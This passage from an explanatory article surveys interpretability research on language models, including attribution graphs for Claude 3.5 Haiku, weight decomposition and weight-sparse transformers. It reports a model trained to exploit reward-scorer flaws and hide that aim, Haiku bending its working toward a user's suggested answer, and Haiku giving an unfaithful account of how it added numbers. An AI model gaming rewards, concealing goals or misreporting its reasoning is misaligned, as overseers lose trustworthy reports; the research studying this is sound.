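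Next, researchers should find out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that have to wait before making a movement. During the wait, cells in both halves of a brain region prepare for the movement. Each half might work alone, both might hold a copy of the plan, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Recordings alone would have been consistent with all three possibilities, but the two interventions together ruled out most of them.

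Finally, to address the problem of too many explanations, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when the training run, task or model size changes. If individual parts differ between networks but the overall procedure remains, researchers should describe the procedure and stop arguing about the parts. Hu and colleagues don't guarantee that this will leave only one description, and they expect that descriptions at several levels may each capture part of the mechanism.

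## How much of a large language model can be explained today?

A commercial language model is far too large for anyone to list all its possible explanations. Researchers therefore often start with a single prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and try to find out how the model gets from there to the next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. (Jack Lindsey is not the Lindsay who wrote about the tools of neuroscience.)

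Interpretability research often explains an output that people have already seen. Using an explanation to predict the output for a new input is harder, especially when that output would otherwise have surprised people. Researchers have done this in only a few cases so far.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one. The first step is to build a more readable replacement for part of the model, because the model's own nodes usually respond to several unrelated things.

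The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it predicts what comes out of a layer of nodes from what goes in, so it can take over the layer's calculation. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is

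ŷ₃ = V₁a₁ + V₂a₂ + V₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are lists of feature activations from the first three layers and the grids V contain weights. Training balances accuracy against the number of active features, as for an autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average for each token.

The replacement was a rough copy of the original, with an average error of 21.7 percent by the researchers' measure. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token in 50 percent of cases. This test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to keep very easy ones from raising the score.

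For a given prompt, the researchers therefore calculate the replacement's error at each layer and correct for it. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original's forward pass. Goodfire, an interpretability company, distinguishes this "local" replacement model from the "full" one without corrections. The local version gives exactly the original's output only because the researchers have filled in whatever was missing, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

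With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a fixed weight, and these effects add up to the second feature's sum. Influence can also pass through other features. Suppose that the output "Austin" gets 40 percent of its input directly from a feature for Texas and 60 percent from a feature for saying "Austin", which itself gets half of its input from the Texas feature. The total influence of the Texas feature is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. For a whole graph, the researchers put the direct shares into a grid A and calculate

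B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers all paths of two steps, A³ all paths of three steps, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program then deletes the features and connections that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so people group related features by hand and label each group.

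The finished graph describes the replacement model, and the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the two-step route.

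Someone who believed the graph was accurate could have predicted that the altered model would answer "Sacramento", and the researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects. But a person can predict the unaltered model's answer about Oakland without the graph, just by knowing the capital of California.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition, like modular addition, has few enough questions that researchers can try them all. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which pairs activated each feature. They then made a graph for 36 + 59.

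One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". A second path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for this combination, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". A third path, of medium precision, helps with the estimate. Among numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, the closest to 92 is 95, so the last digit corrects the estimate's error of three.

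The features for combinations of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step in between. Before its activation function, a feature that reads both numbers has a sum of the form

z(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

Suppose we want it to be on only when a + b is 5. Then z(1, 4) and z(2, 3) must both be positive. But

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

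so z(1, 3) or z(2, 4) must be positive too, and the feature is also on for a sum of 4 or 6. As with XOR, an intermediate layer solves the problem.

The researchers then reversed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. It seems to have kept its estimate of the sum but taken the last digit from 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to be skeptical of this kind of numerical reasoning. The interventions support the division into two paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict the exact effect of a change.

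Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in texts that contain no addition problem. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where few people would have looked for an addition circuit. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36, and the model correctly predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

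After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the graph. A new graph for the longer conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write such explanations by imitating those in its training texts, while training separately shaped how it adds.

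The graph leaves out part of the calculation, so we can't completely rule out that the model carries a 1 somewhere else. But we would expect different mistakes from a model that carries than from one that combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit. In 34 + 25 = 59 there is nothing to carry, so someone who adds column by column can't be wrong by forgetting a carry. A model that uses an estimate might still answer 49 or 69 if the estimate was bad. Examining Haiku's mistakes on sums without carrying would therefore be a fair test of the explanation on new inputs, though such mistakes may be rare.

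Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. One group found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb at single nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues say largely agrees with their own account. Another group found a version of the clock algorithm, which places numbers on circles. Ameisen and colleagues see this as broadly compatible too, because some circles capture the last digit and others the approximate size. But some of the features Ameisen and colleagues found, such as one for answers starting with 95, don't fit this kind of periodic description.

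### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure of a quarter is their own rough judgement, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

Many of the method's failures occur because it copies the attention weights without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which is the main thing to explain. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attention to the graphs and reports new findings, but lists many open questions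 about attention.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but nobody could trace why because almost everything in the graph for those letters was an error node.

The labels researchers give to features are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature for saying "during" covers only some contexts. Even for addition, they first thought the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", and noticed the error only when they looked at all 10,000 pairs of numbers. Outside arithmetic, researchers don't have such a complete set of cases to check their labels against.

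The replacement model may also compute the right activations in a different way from the original. When the researchers changed features in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, but the differences grew with each further layer. This fits the results so far, in which the graphs are often right about which group of features matters but much less reliable about exact effects many layers later.

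Other teams can check some of this work on public models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### When a graph helps with a new input

A trained person needs one or two hours to get an overall picture from a graph, and can make the graph only after running the model on the prompt. The graph therefore helps people predict the model's outputs only if what they learn from it also applies to other prompts.

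In one example, Haiku was asked to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, by a user who said they had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. If so, a different suggestion should lead to a different cosine. The researchers tried other suggestions, and the model's written working consistently ended at the suggested answer. On an easier question that needed the square root of 64, it always calculated 8, whatever the user suggested. The graphs had therefore led to correct predictions for new inputs. Someone who knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users might have guessed the first result, but would have found it harder to predict which question the suggestions wouldn't affect.

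The graphs also suggest when Haiku will make something up. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Lindsey and colleagues traced one invented answer to this mechanism. A researcher's name was familiar enough to switch off the "can't answer" features, even though the model could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers. Without looking at any weights, a user can therefore expect more inventions about people whose names are familiar to the model but whose work is not. The user still can't predict which answers will be wrong.

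A model's activations sometimes indicate a word it will output later. The model Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70 percent of cases. Someone reading the features could therefore have guessed the rhyme several words ahead. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems, and the guess would come only moments before the model finished the line.

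### Splitting up the weights

Attribution graphs explain a substitute for the model's calculation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights themselves instead. Each part measures how far the activations lie along one direction, and adds that amount along another direction. For example, a part might measure the first activation minus the second, and add twice the result to one number and once the result to another:

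| | From activation 1 | From activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To number 1 | 2 | −2 |
| To number 2 | 1 | −1 |

When the activations are 5 and 3, this part adds 4 and 2. When they are 3 and 3, it adds nothing, so we could delete it for that input without changing the output. All the parts plus a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

Training aims to find parts such that each input needs as few of them as possible. Parts count as unneeded only if deleting any combination of them preserves the output. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the score, so both count as needed. During training, a program searches for the combinations of unneeded parts whose deletion changes the output most.

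Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of the GPT-2 in Anand's spreadsheet. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 21 years to calculate one token. The researchers split the model's 24 weight grids, but not its embedding table, into 38,912 parts. After training, 9,972 of these parts were still in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

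For one token, the 205 parts contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original grids. Even 300,000 numbers are far more than a person can keep in mind. All 9,972 parts together contain about as many numbers as the grids, so the full description isn't shorter than the weights. That description can help only if people can replace most of the parts with labels.

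Many parts have plausible labels. One responds to the word "it", and another to verbs such as "is" in phrases like "there is". The method also seems less prone to splitting features than transcoders are. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, training still used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. The method can handle attention too. The model tends to attend to the token just before the current one, and the researchers traced this behavior to a pair of parts spread across several attention heads. When they ignored this pair's contribution, none of the heads that had attended strongly to recent tokens still did so.

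How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones we keep:

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training after which the original did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

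The loss here depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 percent, and a loss of 3.02 corresponds to 4.9 percent. The outputs are therefore similar on the whole, but the short description misses the last few improvements in a language model, which take most of the training.

The decomposition can still fail under a targeted search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. After 20 steps of this search, the output probabilities differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a common measure, where 0 means no difference. After 160 steps, they differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they agree that the decomposition is "not at all robust" to the longer one.

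The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and they call the result a proof of concept. As with "Sacramento", the result applies to an altered model. In principle, the approach should work better than attribution graphs on new inputs, because the weights stay the same for every text. So far, if we know that a part responds to the word "it", we can say when that part will probably be used, but rarely which word the model will produce next.

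### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network that is easier to explain, instead of explaining an ordinary one afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, their program kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each node had few enough connections for a person to follow.

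"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) studies language models in which most weights are zero. The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. For each task, they deleted as many nodes as they could while the model still did it well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. In the circuit for quotation marks, one node detects any opening mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. Attention uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies the second node's value to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

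Anyone who knows Python can predict that output without the circuit. In a second task, the model has to predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers concluded that the model should fail on long lists, and it did. The circuit helped people foresee a specific kind of mistake on new inputs, which is rare in this field.

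Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and for a given size, removing more weights makes a model less capable. Larger sparse models offer a better compromise between capability and readability, but it has proved hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Studying a sparse model also explains only that model. Early experiments with linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones are promising, but they don't yet make a commercial chatbot readable.

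### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Given these difficulties, researchers disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by how well they perform on safety-related tasks. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, switched to the pragmatic approach. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering.

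The pragmatic side's best argument is that people can measure usefulness. Researchers can test a tool for detecting harmful requests on new requests and compare it with a simpler tool. Simple tools have done well in such comparisons, as ordinary classifiers did against sparse autoencoders. A company can also use a detector without knowing how the model does addition. By contrast, an elegant description of a model's features may turn out to depend on the method that found it, and researchers might spend years on it before they notice.

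Gao made the case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. Supporters of this goal worry about cases that nobody has tested. A classifier that works on known harmful requests may fail on a new kind, and its past success doesn't show that it will catch one. Bushnaq and colleagues complain that, with present methods, it is hard to predict how a model will behave on texts unlike those that researchers have studied. It is especially hard to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because that claim covers every part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues admit that if their method found no problem, this would be only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one.

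This argument shows why a complete explanation would be valuable, but not that anyone can find one. Lindsey and colleagues report that describing even simple answers faithfully seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A complete account of that size might be no easier to use than the weights. Those who seek a complete explanation can reply that better units of description might shorten it, as waves did for a network that does modular addition. But ARC failed to explain a network with only 432 parameters, so nobody can take this for granted.

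Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case that partly supports the pragmatic side. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores chatbots' answers, and that had learned to hide this aim when asked about it. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 texts with the same content but no conversation format. The model often added an unrequested verse about the task to its poems, because the scoring software supposedly gave such verses higher scores. Suppressing the features for the flaws lowered the probability of starting such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent. A partial explanation was therefore enough to find and weaken the behaviour. However, the researchers knew which aim to look for, and the search would be much harder without that knowledge.

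As of late 2026, neither side has evidence that settles the matter. Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding models makes them safer, and list false confidence from partial explanations among the risks. Nobody has published a complete explanation of a commercial language model. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues split up is about 16,000 times smaller than Mistral Large 4, and their short description of it already loses much of what training achieved. The pragmatic side has tools that work on existing tests, but these tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to include.
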